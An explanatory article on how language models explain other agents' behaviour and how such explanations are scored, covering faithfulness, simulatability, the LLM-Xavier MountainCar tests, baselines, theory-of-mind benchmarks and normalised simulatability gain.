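# Can a language model explain why another agent acted as it did, and how should such explanations be scored?

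## What explaining another agent's behaviour means

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that plays a video game, a warehouse robot or a chatbot that books flights. Explaining an agent's behaviour means saying why it did what it did. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge quantities of human text to write more of it. Given a record of what another agent did, a language model will nearly always produce an explanation, but finding out whether the explanation is true of that agent takes much more work.

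Suppose a man drives to work by the back road every morning. His neighbour tells a visitor why, and the visitor predicts which road the man will take tomorrow. The man is the *target agent*, whose behaviour needs explaining. The neighbour is the *explainer*, which in this report is a language model. The visitor is the *predictor*, a person or model that uses the explanation to predict what the target agent will do.

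The vocabulary for behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which AI agents learn by trial and error. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, use a simple form of it to study how well language models can follow what another agent is doing. A *state* is the situation at one moment, as far as it bears on the choice, such as where the driver's car is and how heavy the traffic is. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, such as turning left. A *reward* is a number that scores a step, such as minus one for every minute on the road. The *policy* is the rule, written down or learned, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It is written π: S → A, a function from the set of states to the set of actions. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, actions and, if they were logged, rewards. Language-model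 agents leave a *log*, which is the step-by-step record of their messages, their calls to tools such as a search engine, and what the tools returned.

An explanation is about the agent's policy, but the explainer usually sees a trajectory or a log, which shows the policy only in the states the agent passed through.

### A robot, a ramp and a crowd

In an invented example, a delivery robot has to get from the mail room to a laboratory. The short corridor has a ramp and, this morning, a crowd. The robot takes the long corridor. One explainer writes that it avoids people, another that it avoids ramps. Both explanations fit the route it took, so studying that route further won't show which is right. Sending the robot out again once the crowd has gone would help, because a robot that avoids people would then take the short corridor, while one that avoids ramps would take the long one again.

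| What the short corridor contains | Robot avoids people | Robot avoids ramps | Robot avoids both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp and crowd (observed) | long | long | long |
| Ramp only | short | long | long |
| Crowd only | long | short | long |
| Neither | short | short | short |

A robot that avoids both ramps and crowds is harder to test. If a tester removes only the crowd, the robot still goes the long way because of the ramp, and the tester could wrongly conclude that people make no difference to its choice. Only a trial with a crowd and no ramp would show that the crowd is also enough to make it take the long way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of work on explanation in philosophy and psychology, calls this pattern multiple sufficient causes.

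The same review stresses that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. If they ask why the agent took the long corridor rather than the short one, the answer should mention the crowd or the ramp, but if they ask why it took the long corridor rather than waiting for the crowd to clear, the answer should mention time. People also want only one or two of an event's many causes. A true explanation can therefore leave out nearly all of them, and an evaluator has to establish which contrast the asker meant before marking an answer wrong.

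### Three kinds of "why" claim

An answer to "Why did the agent take the long corridor?" may be a claim about the situation, the agent's goal, or what happened inside the agent. A single sentence often mixes these claims, which makes it harder to test because different evidence would refute each one.

"Because of the crowd" is a claim that the action depended on a feature of the situation. It implies that the robot would have taken the short corridor if there had been no crowd. Such a statement, about a case that differs from the real one in a specified way, is called a *counterfactual*. A tester can refute it by removing the crowd, keeping everything else the same, and finding that the robot still avoids the short corridor. The test is just as simple with text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, delete part of a model's input,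 such as the words "Hint: B" in a quiz question, and check whether the model's answer changes. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a language model to turn explanations of an agent in the survival game Crafter into testable hypotheses, for example that the agent attacks zombies because its health is high. If the agent attacks just as readily when its health is low, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

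"To protect the parcel" is a claim about a goal. The 2017 review borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. To refute a goal claim, a tester looks for a situation in which the goal calls for a different action. If the robot still goes round the crowd when it has no parcel, protecting the parcel was probably not its goal, although this trial doesn't count against the claim that "it avoids people". A defender of the goal claim can always reply that the robot pursues the goal badly, or that its sensors failed to register the empty tray, so one failed trial only weakens the claim, but a run of them should be enough to reject it. If an engineer wrote a rule that keeps the robot out of the short corridor, the purpose is the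 engineer's, as with the ball bearings, and the place to look for it is the design notes.

Other claims describe the internal process, such as that the robot counted the people on its camera, estimated the delay and compared the two routes. A stored table that lists the short corridor as slow at this hour could produce the same choice. Behaviour can refute a process claim that predicts the wrong actions, but correct predictions do not establish the claim, because another process may produce the same actions. Direct evidence comes from changing the agent's internal values. In activation patching, one of the methods Li and colleagues use, the experimenter runs a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaces some of its internal values with those from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and measures how the output changes. The equivalent for the robot would be to replace its estimate of the delay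 and see whether it switches corridors.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes the same distinction for robot policies that write out their reasoning before they move. It separates "behavioural" faithfulness, which observers can judge from recorded traces alone, from "mechanistic" faithfulness, which requires interventions showing that the written steps cause the action. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that reasoning text in general may describe a valid way to reach an answer that is not how the model computed it.

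### Faithfulness, plausibility, simulatability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing two qualities of an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind a decision or, for agents generally, what drives the behaviour. *Plausibility* is how convincing it seems to a reader, whether or not it is true of the agent. In their worst case, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive reason that had nothing to do with the forecast. Conversely, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model may get an answer wrong and describe its own bad reasoning faithfully. It also cites studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive when its answer was incorrect.

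Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion of an explanation should play no part in measuring faithfulness. If raters understood the model well enough to judge, nobody would need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Scoring explanations against "correct" reasons written by people has a similar flaw, because those reasons reflect what the model should have done. This argument seems right about people who only read an explanation and grade it. It doesn't apply when people use the explanation to predict the agent's next action, because their predictions are scored against what the agent does.

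They also think that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because an explanation approximates a process and so loses information, and some input will expose the gap. They want faithfulness to be judged by degree instead. "It avoids people" might be a good account of the robot's behaviour on weekday mornings even if the robot drives into a crowd when its battery is low.

Nobody can look up an agent's true reasons, so researchers use proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The most important proxy for agents is *simulatability*, which is how well a predictor can anticipate the target agent's behaviour given the explanation. The idea goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez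 and Kim, 2017), which proposed two experiments. In "forward simulation", a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In "counterfactual simulation", the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the model to give a different one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) replaced the second task with one that is easier to run at scale, in which people see an edited input, such as the robot's corridor without the crowd, and predict what the model will do.

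In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. They score an explanation by comparing the observer's accuracy with and without it.

An explanation can predict behaviour well and still be wrong. Suppose the short corridor is crowded every morning and never in the afternoon. Then "it takes the long corridor in the mornings" predicts the robot's route exactly as well as "it avoids people" does, until the short corridor is crowded one afternoon. A good score in familiar situations is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason is right. How to test an explanation also depends on how much the explainer meant to claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim separate local explanations, such as why a bank rejected a particular loan application, from global ones about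 how a system behaves in general. "It went round the crowd this morning" is local, so a test in a new situation is relevant only if we assume that the robot would treat the next crowd the same way.

### Where plausible reasons come from

People were giving fluent reasons with little knowledge behind them before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people had to say what had influenced their own judgments, and found that they were frequently wrong. When people who had not taken part read a description of the experiment and guessed at the influences, their guesses closely resembled the participants' reports, including the errors. In a word-association study, observers estimated how likely certain cue words were to affect certain answers. Their estimates correlated positively with participants' reports about themselves,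 but both correlated slightly negatively with the cues' actual effects.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were drawing on the same causal theories, many of which came from their culture. For example, a man who is asked why he enjoyed a party may say that he liked the people there. They suspect that he has consulted a general theory of why people enjoy parties and quickly checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

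Language models learn from human text, which is full of such theories. People have written plenty about robots that stop for pedestrians and wheels that struggle on slopes. A model can therefore produce "it avoids people" for the delivery robot using only the presence of a crowd from the trajectory, and would produce it just as fluently for a robot that avoids ramps. Jacovi and Goldberg made this point about an earlier kind of system, a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its training encourages plausible explanations but doesn't guarantee faithful ones.

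Such guesses can be right. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people report their reasons correctly whenever the real cause is one that anybody would expect, and a language model should likewise be right about an agent with ordinary habits. Lu and colleagues suspect that common knowledge about cars and hills helped their models predict an agent in MountainCar, a toy task in which a car has to climb a slope. But trained agents also do odd things, and an explainer that relies on common sense will explain those wrongly. In Lu and colleagues' study, a human reviewer marked the models' judgments of 50 possible next moves. The reviewer's marks differed from the automatic ones partly because the agent had occasionally acted illogically, and the reviewer counted its actual move as wrong.

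### Explaining oneself and explaining another

A person knows that she is hungry without watching herself walk to the fridge. Philosophers call this *privileged access*, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the hunger example to ask whether language models have anything like it. A model that explains its own behaviour at least runs on the network that produced the behaviour, whereas a second model has only inputs and outputs to work from unless someone gives it internal data.

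Mayne and colleagues found that an outside model's explanations were slightly less useful for prediction than a model's own. They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and replaced each model's explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations delivered between 30% and 36% of the possible improvement in prediction, depending on the model family. The outside explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower, so they provided about nine tenths of the benefit. This is weaker evidence about explaining robots and game players, because both explainers here were language models that had already given the same answer.

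Li and colleagues found a wider gap when the question concerned internal states. They gave several explainers the internal values of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained them to describe what the values encoded. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 50 out of 100 at describing its own internal states of a kind absent from the training examples. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, scored 21. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 49, which suggests that the score depends on how alike the two networks are inside.

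Researchers have also questioned self-explanation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment by Song and colleagues on a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting, and a different model that read the same text guessed the temperature just as well. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a test in which models predict labels computed from their own internal states. They found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

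Many target agents cannot explain themselves. A delivery robot's policy outputs only wheel commands, so a second model has to explain its behaviour. That model can draw on the trajectory, anything else the evaluator shows it, and general knowledge about how such agents tend to behave. When the trajectory fits two reasons equally well, as it does in the corridor, the model has to use general knowledge to choose between them, unless the evaluator supplies a run without the crowd.

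## Predicting the agent's actions and the state changes they cause

To test whether a language model understands an agent, a tester can show it part of a trajectory, hide the next step and ask what happened. The record contains the answer, so nobody has to judge how good the model's reply sounds. In June 2024, Lu and colleagues built such a test, LLM-Xavier, for agents that had learned by trial and error. They tested GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Those models are long out of date, and their scores are mostly of historical interest. The test is still worth examining closely because later tests use versions of its questions, and because a model can do well on some of them without knowing anything about the agent.

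### Four questions about a recorded run

MountainCar is the simplest of the tasks. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and must reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. At each step the agent accelerates left, accelerates right or does neither, and it loses one point of reward.

The language model first reads a task description that covers what the numbers in a state mean (here the car's position and velocity), which actions exist, how the reward works, the equations that turn one state into the next, and when a run ends. It then reads the state, action and reward at each of the last H steps of the trajectory, where the tester chooses H. The prompt describes the agent as "optimally trained for solving the given task". It ends with one of four questions about the step right after this history,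 labelled step n in the table below.

| Question | What the model sees besides the history | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | state at step n | action at step n |
| Last action | states at steps n and n + 1 | action at step n |
| Next state | state and action at step n | state at step n + 1 |
| Last state | action at step n, state at step n + 1 | state at step n |

The model writes out its reasoning and then answers in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the answer and compare it with the record. The program then repeats the process for the next step. Lu and colleagues collected roughly 2,000 recorded steps for this. They give the number of tasks as seven in their text but list eight in their table: five classic control problems, and three in which a robot arm pushes, slides or lifts an object.

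Scoring is easy when the agent picks from a short list of actions, like MountainCar's three. The score is the share of the model's answers that match what the agent did. Other agents choose from a continuous range. In Pendulum, the agent picks a torque to swing a pendulum upright, and a model is very unlikely to predict a recorded torque of 1.273 exactly. So the testers divided the range into ten bins and counted an answer as right if it fell into the same bin as the agent's action. They tried asking the model to name the bin, and also tried asking it for a number, which the program then put into a bin.

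Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 both scored much higher when they gave a number instead of naming a bin. Llama 3 8B reached at most 10.87% when it had to name the bin, about the same as guessing at random among ten options, and 47.73% when it gave a number. GPT-3.5 went from 39.19% to 56.82%. The task was the same in both versions, so a good part of the low score probably came from trouble with sorting numbers into categories, as Lu and colleagues also suggest.

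Bins can also count a near miss as wrong and a larger miss as right. If the torque runs from −2 to 2, each of ten equal bins is 0.4 wide. When the agent chose 0.41, a forecast of 0.39 is then wrong, while a forecast of 0.79 is right. Measuring the distance between the forecast and the actual value avoids this. *SOM* (2026), a study in which language models forecast the numbers that opponents will pick in a guessing game, uses the average error as a percentage of the true number, though that wouldn't work for a torque that keeps passing through zero. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 played out simulated nuclear crises and forecast each other's moves on a numbered escalation ladder. GPT-5.2's forecasts were off by 97 points on average, with a bias of 43 points toward underestimating aggression, which a count of matching bins would not have shown.

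For continuous states, LLM-Xavier asks the model to predict whether each element of the state, such as position or velocity, will increase, decrease or stay unchanged, rather than its numerical value. LLM-Xavier scores the predictions for each element separately and for the state as a whole.

The ranges below cover the three models' average accuracies when the prompts numbered the steps of the history. Acrobot is a two-part arm that the agent has to swing above a certain height.

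| Question | MountainCar | Acrobot | Pendulum (bins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | 69–87% | 45–65% | 4–17% |
| Last action | 74–80% | 42–55% | 2–21% |
| Next state | 34–41% | 0–0.4% | 5–8% |
| Last state | 22–35% | 0.6–2.9% | 5–8% |

The Acrobot state scores are near zero, as one would expect if an answer counts only when the labels for all six elements of the state are right. Someone who picked one of three labels at random for each element would get the whole state right about once in 700 tries.

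A longer history generally improved action prediction at first, then stopped helping, and in some cases made Llama 3 70B worse. Deleting the task description lowered most scores even though the recorded numbers stayed the same, so the models were evidently using what they knew about cars and hills as well as the pattern in the data.

### One step of MountainCar, worked through

Some of these questions have very little to do with the agent, as a single step of arithmetic shows. The documentation for the standard software version of the task, Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, gives the rule for the next velocity v′ and the next position x′:

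v′ = v + (a − 1) × 0.001 − 0.0025 × cos(3x)

x′ = x + v′

Here a is 0 for left, 1 for no acceleration and 2 for right. The engine's force is 0.001 and gravity is 0.0025. Suppose the car is at x = −0.5, just to the right of the lowest point of the valley, and is moving right at v = 0.01. The cosine of −1.5 is about 0.07, so gravity reduces the velocity by a little under 0.0002. Any other change in velocity comes from the agent's action.

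| Action | Next velocity | Velocity label | Next position | Position label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.0108 | increase | −0.4892 | increase |
| None | 0.0098 | decrease | −0.4902 | increase |
| Left | 0.0088 | decrease | −0.4912 | increase |

The car is already moving right and one push can't reverse it, so its position will increase whatever the agent does. A forecast that "position will increase" would therefore be correct for any agent in that state. The new velocity depends on the action, so a model that forecasts 0.0108 without knowing the action has in effect predicted that the agent would accelerate right.

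LLM-Xavier's labels lose some of this, since "decrease" covers both doing nothing and accelerating left. In much of the valley they lose all of it, because gravity is stronger than the engine and the velocity changes in the same direction whichever action the agent takes. This happens wherever cos(3x) is above 0.4 or below −0.4, which means everywhere to the left of about −0.66 and between about −0.39 and 0.39. The label depends on the action only near the valley floor and close to the flag.

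A bigger problem with treating the next-state score as a measure of knowledge about the agent is that the question includes the action. A model that answers "velocity will increase" after reading "accelerate right" has shown that it can apply an equation from its prompt. That is worth knowing, but it is evidence of the model's ability to do physics rather than its knowledge of the agent.

The last-action question sounds more promising, since the answer is something the agent chose. In general, the probability of an action, given the states before and after it, depends on two things multiplied together:

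P(action | before, after) ∝ P(action | before) × P(after | before, action)

The first factor on the right is the agent's policy and the second is the physics. In MountainCar, the physics alone is usually enough to identify the last action. If the velocity was 0.01 at x = −0.5 and is now 0.0108, the agent must have accelerated right, whatever its policy. (The exceptions are at the walls and at the speed limit, where different actions can lead to the same state.) So a model could identify the last action nearly every time while knowing nothing about this agent. The three models scored 74% to 80%. Llama 3 70B scored 77% on the last action but 87% on the next action, which the physics can't determine. A model using the physics should have shown the opposite pattern, so Llama was probably relying on what such a car usually does.

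Only the question about the next action bears directly on the agent's policy, and even that one a model can answer by working out what a good driver would do. The prompt describes the agent as optimal, and MountainCar is a textbook problem whose solution the model has very likely read. This shortcut works when the agent is good at its task, but it fails for an agent with a strange habit or mistaken beliefs about its surroundings, which is the sort of agent people most want explained.

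### What a predictor with no understanding would score

The 87% is well above the one in three that random guessing would get right, but random guessing is the only baseline Lu and colleagues mention, and it is a very weak one.

If an agent changes its action three times in a run of 100 steps, a predictor that always repeats the previous action gets 96 of the last 99 steps right. The three it misses are the steps where the agent changed its action, which are the ones that need explaining. Another simple rule is to predict that the agent will push whichever way the car is already moving. Pushing that way is a well-known solution to the task, and the rule requires no history. If an agent accelerates right on 70% of its steps, always predicting "right" scores 70%. Without scores for rules like these on the same steps, nobody can tell whether 87% accuracy reflects any understanding of the agent.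 A tester can also report accuracy only on the steps where the simple rules are wrong, which leaves fewer but much more informative steps.

State forecasts have the same weakness. The spacecraft in LunarLander is descending most of the time, so "height will decrease" is usually right, as Lu and colleagues point out. The problem is starker in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the next board. A baseline that always predicts no movement scored 81.5% when units were marked one by one, which could suggest a fairly good understanding of the game, but it got the whole board right only 1.7% of the time.

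Adding an upper reference point to the lower one makes the scores between them easier to interpret. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses both for simulated pedestrians who each walk to one of 24 destinations. The low reference ranks the destinations by how often the same pedestrian went there on ten earlier walks. The high reference uses the fact that the simulator produces nearly shortest paths, and comes close to the best possible forecast. The low reference is also a fair baseline for an explanation, since it is based on a pedestrian's habits and none of the reasons for them.

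Upper limits matter most when the agent behaves partly at random. Suppose the delivery robot's software chooses its route at random each morning, with a 70% chance of taking the long corridor. A predictor that assigns the long corridor a probability of 70% will answer "long" every time and be right on about 70% of mornings, and so will one that assigns it 100%. Asking for the probabilities distinguishes the two. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If the robot takes the long corridor on seven mornings out of ten, the 70% forecast scores 0.21 and the 100% forecast scores 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every morning.

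*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested models against opponents whose true move probabilities were known. The models played repeated rounds of a two-choice hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins by matching the opponent's choice and the hider wins by avoiding it. After training on good moves, the language model Qwen2.5-7B earned more in both roles against the most advanced opponent it had trained on, but it still predicted opponents' next moves poorly. On six short recorded games, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, while always answering 50% would have given 0.052. Six games is a small sample, but the gap is large and gives good reason not to infer from a model's successful play that it can predict the other player.

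### Forecasting the world and forecasting the agent

Ni and colleagues found a neat way to separate knowledge of the rules from knowledge of the players. In Diplomacy everybody writes orders in secret and the orders take effect together. One version of the prediction task shows the model every player's orders. The other shows it only one player's, so it also has to anticipate the remaining six. The relation between the two is

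P(next board | history, own orders) = Σ P(others' orders | history, own orders) × P(next board | history, all orders)

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. The second factor is the rules of the game, and the first is what the other agents will choose.

OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, a recent model, predicted 40.5% of boards exactly when it was shown all the orders, but 7.5% when the other players' orders were hidden. A baseline that carried out the one known set of orders and assumed that everyone else stood still predicted 7.7%. The model and the baseline also scored about the same on the unit-by-unit measure, at 83.3% and 83.0%. The model's beliefs about the other players therefore made its predictions almost no more accurate than assuming they would stand still.

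Training on recorded games raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at predicting the exact board to 65.1% when it saw all players' orders and 20.8% when it saw only one player's. Nearly all of its correct predictions with one player's orders came from quiet phases of the game. In phases when armies move and fight, it got 1.8% of boards right, against 1.9% for the rule that every unit stays put. Longer histories and bigger models did little to close the gap between seeing all orders and seeing one player's. Predicting the exact board is a very demanding standard, though, and human Diplomacy players try not to be predictable.

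Much current work on "world models" concerns only the second factor, the state changes that actions cause. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that predict what a web page, a phone or a computer terminal will return after an agent's action, across seven domains. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that strong models with no special training get only modest exact-match scores when something non-trivial changes in a text game. It also reports that smaller models with training get close to perfect scores in well-structured simulated households but much lower ones on an open-ended shopping site. All of these tests give the model the agent's action, as LLM-Xavier's next-state question does, so a model could pass them all without being able to explain why any agent acts as it does.

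Their scoring methods are still worth borrowing. Exact matching counts a correct state as wrong if the model words it differently, so *From Word to World* (2025) treats its exact-match score for one text game as a lower bound. *MemWM* (2026) proposes checking whether a forecast preserves the facts that matter for behaviour. This is the better standard for explaining an agent, because an error about a rug's colour usually matters less than an error about whether a door is locked.

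Knowing how the world works also matters indirectly for explanation. "It backed up to get a run at the hill" makes sense as a reason only if backing up does give the car a run at the hill. An explainer that misunderstands the physics will fail to explain good actions or will attribute them to the wrong purpose.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

The models in LLM-Xavier had to write out their reasoning. Lu and colleagues reviewed this reasoning by hand for 50 MountainCar steps and sorted the mistakes into six types. One response could contain several.

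| Type of error | An example | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | worries that the car will overshoot the flag, when passing it is the goal | 9 | 30 | 16 |
| Logic | can't see why a slow car short of the flag would accelerate towards it | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| History | claims the agent has been accelerating right when its last three actions were left | 3 | 18 | 4 |
| Physics | thinks that a car coasting uphill keeps its momentum | 1 | 2 | 3 |
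| Mathematics | ignores a minus sign and reads a falling position as rising | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| Missing information | doesn't realise that the car needs a run-up from the left | 9 | 10 | 13 |

Lu and colleagues found that when a model made the arithmetic error of dropping minus signs, its reasoning became awkward but its final decision was seldom much worse. So a model can describe the car as moving the wrong way and still name the right action. A test that marks only the action gives this answer full credit, even though anyone who reads the explanation learns something false.

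Comparing the two better models supports the same point. GPT-3.5 made 29 reasoning errors and Llama 3 70B made 42. GPT-3.5 often explained that the car has to go left to gather momentum, the central fact about this task, while Llama 3 70B rarely mentioned it. Yet Llama 3 70B predicted the next action correctly 87% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-3.5. The choice of explainer would therefore depend on which figures one used. The error counts come from only one task and 50 steps, so they are weak evidence on their own.

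In the same review, a person and a program each marked the models' judgments of 50 possible next moves. The program checked the judgments against what the agent did.

| Model | Human marking | Automatic marking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 65% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the comparison between models is consistent under both methods, and that this validates the automatic one. That is generous, since the top two models swap places and, with 50 steps, the margin of error on each figure is around 13 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 60% from 67%. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would also score 50%, which Llama 3 8B barely beat. But the automatic marking doesn't need this support, because where the two methods disagree over something silly the agent did, the program's answer is the right one for explaining this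 agent.

A model can also predict well from an account of an agent that the model's makers know to be false. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model use an agent's observed behavior to write many short Python programs, each a guess at the rule the agent follows. Each program gains weight every time it predicts the action the agent took and loses weight when it doesn't, with a small allowance for noise. The method, called ROTE, then runs the most likely programs on the current situation and predicts the next action by a vote among them. It beat direct prompting and imitation learning by as much as 50% in accuracy, and it predicted people about as well as other people did.

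Each of ROTE's programs is a kind of explanation, and it is far easier to test than a paragraph of prose because anyone can run it in a new situation. The instructions tell the language model to assume that the agent follows a simple, fixed rule, even if the real agent plans ahead or acts partly at random. In one set of tests, the real agent was itself a language model doing household chores. A twenty-line program with the rule "bring each toy to a chair" can predict such an agent well, but this doesn't show that the agent contains a twenty-line program. Jha and colleagues scored forecasts both one and ten steps ahead. The longer forecasts are a useful test because repeating the previous action works far less well over ten steps than over one.

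### Knowing what someone believes and mispredicting what they do

The opposite failure, in which a model states an agent's situation correctly but forecasts an action that doesn't follow from it, is just as common. The best evidence concerns characters in stories and falls under *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others believe and want and what they will do as a result.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Across 1,147 such stories, GPT-5 correctly answered 98.5% of the awareness questions, 64.4% of the behaviour questions and 40.0% of the judgment questions. Each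 question has two possible answers, so random guessing would get about 50%.

Five of the 21 models did better on the behaviour questions, led by o1-preview with 84.1%. GPT-4o got only 15.3% of the judgments right, whereas a model guessing at random would have scored nearer to 50%. Scores that low come from a consistent mistake, which a worked example in the paper illustrates. Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because the toolbox contained a snake. It based its prediction on information that the neighbour had no way of knowing.

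A model that explains an agent's actions is in the same position as the reader of these stories. It may have information about a crowd around the corner that the robot's camera can't see, and it is then liable to cite the crowd as the reason the robot turned.

When Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own reply into the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. The models evidently had the relevant fact but weren't using it. But the reminder also hints that awareness matters, which may explain some of the improvement.

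Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured how much of the gap such help can close. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour questions to 63.2%, and adding a small, temporary round of training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model solved examples raised it to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%, so the model hadn't simply learned to think about what people know. Saxena and colleagues caution that recovering the right answer with help doesn't prove the knowledge was there all along. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, in which models are trained to write an if-then rule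 linking what a character perceives to what the character believes and does before they answer.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Gu and colleagues measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same Llama model on the same questions. Saxena and colleagues tested three models on another benchmark, and none was more than 8.5 points better at recognising attitudes than at following beliefs through several steps. On a third benchmark, one model showed the reverse pattern.

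In hide-and-seek, by contrast, GPT-5.4 had trouble inferring its opponent's beliefs but could usually act on them when told. Xie and colleagues asked it to report what its opponent believed, using only the history of play, and its reports were less accurate than a constant guess (a mean squared error of 0.027 against 0.013). When they gave it the true belief, it picked the best action in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%. Mary's ignorance of the mould is obvious on reflection, so a model only has to remember to use it, but an opponent's shifting expectations are hard to work out. Most agents whose actions people want explained are probably more like the opponent, since their records don't state what they have noticed or what they expect.

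Using a belief to act is a further step. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, distinguishes "literal" theory of mind (predicting another agent's behaviour) from "functional" theory of mind (responding well to that behaviour). *ToMAS* (2026), which studies failures in teams of language models, cites work in which leading models could report a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on the hardest tasks that required acting on them.

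A wrong forecast therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. If an explainer writes that the robot didn't know about the crowd and then predicts that it will avoid the crowd, the explanation may be true and the forecast a separate mistake. A fairer test of the explanation is to give it to a different predictor and compare that predictor's accuracy with and without it.

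## Measuring how much an explanation improves prediction

A tester can score an explanation separately from the explainer's own forecasts by giving it to a separate predictor. The predictor forecasts what the target agent will do in a test situation, once without the explanation and once with it, and the tester compares both forecasts with what the agent does. If the forecast made with the explanation is more accurate, the explanation contained something useful.

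Apart from the explanation itself, the predictor must see the same information in both rounds. Suppose it has to forecast which way the delivery robot will go tomorrow, when the crowd will be gone but the ramp will still be there. In one round it also reads "the robot took the long corridor today because it avoids people". If the predictor isn't told today's route in the other round, the explanation will get credit for supplying the route as well as the reason.

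### Gain and normalised gain

The *simulatability gain* is the difference between the two accuracies:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

If a predictor gets 700 of 1,000 forecasts right without explanations and 790 right with them, the gain is 0.09, or nine percentage points. The same nine points would be more impressive if the predictor had started at 90%, since it could then have gained only ten. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement and call the result *normalised simulatability gain*, or NSG:

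NSG = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

In the example, the NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every forecast right, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means the predictor would have done better without them.

Both figures are net of any errors the explanations cause, so ninety extra correct forecasts could mean that the explanations fixed 90 errors and caused none, or that they fixed 190 and caused 100. Both counts are worth reporting, because in the second case one explanation in ten turned a right forecast into a wrong one. NSG is also unstable when the predictor is already very accurate without explanations. If it gets 980 of 1,000 forecasts right, five more correct forecasts give an NSG of 0.25 and five fewer give −0.25, and either change could be luck.

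Randomness in the target lowers the highest score an explanation can reach, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose a perfect predictor, which knows the target's most likely answer to every question, would be right only 94% of the time. The highest possible NSG is then (0.94 − 0.70) ÷ 0.30 = 0.80, and the measured 0.30 is three eighths of that.

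A true explanation of a random choice may receive no credit. In one of Mayne and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between two car crashes with the same number of deaths, and explained that it had chosen "arbitrarily". That may well be accurate, but it doesn't help predict the next choice. A tester who asks for probabilities and uses the Brier score can at least reward a predictor for moving its forecast towards 50%.

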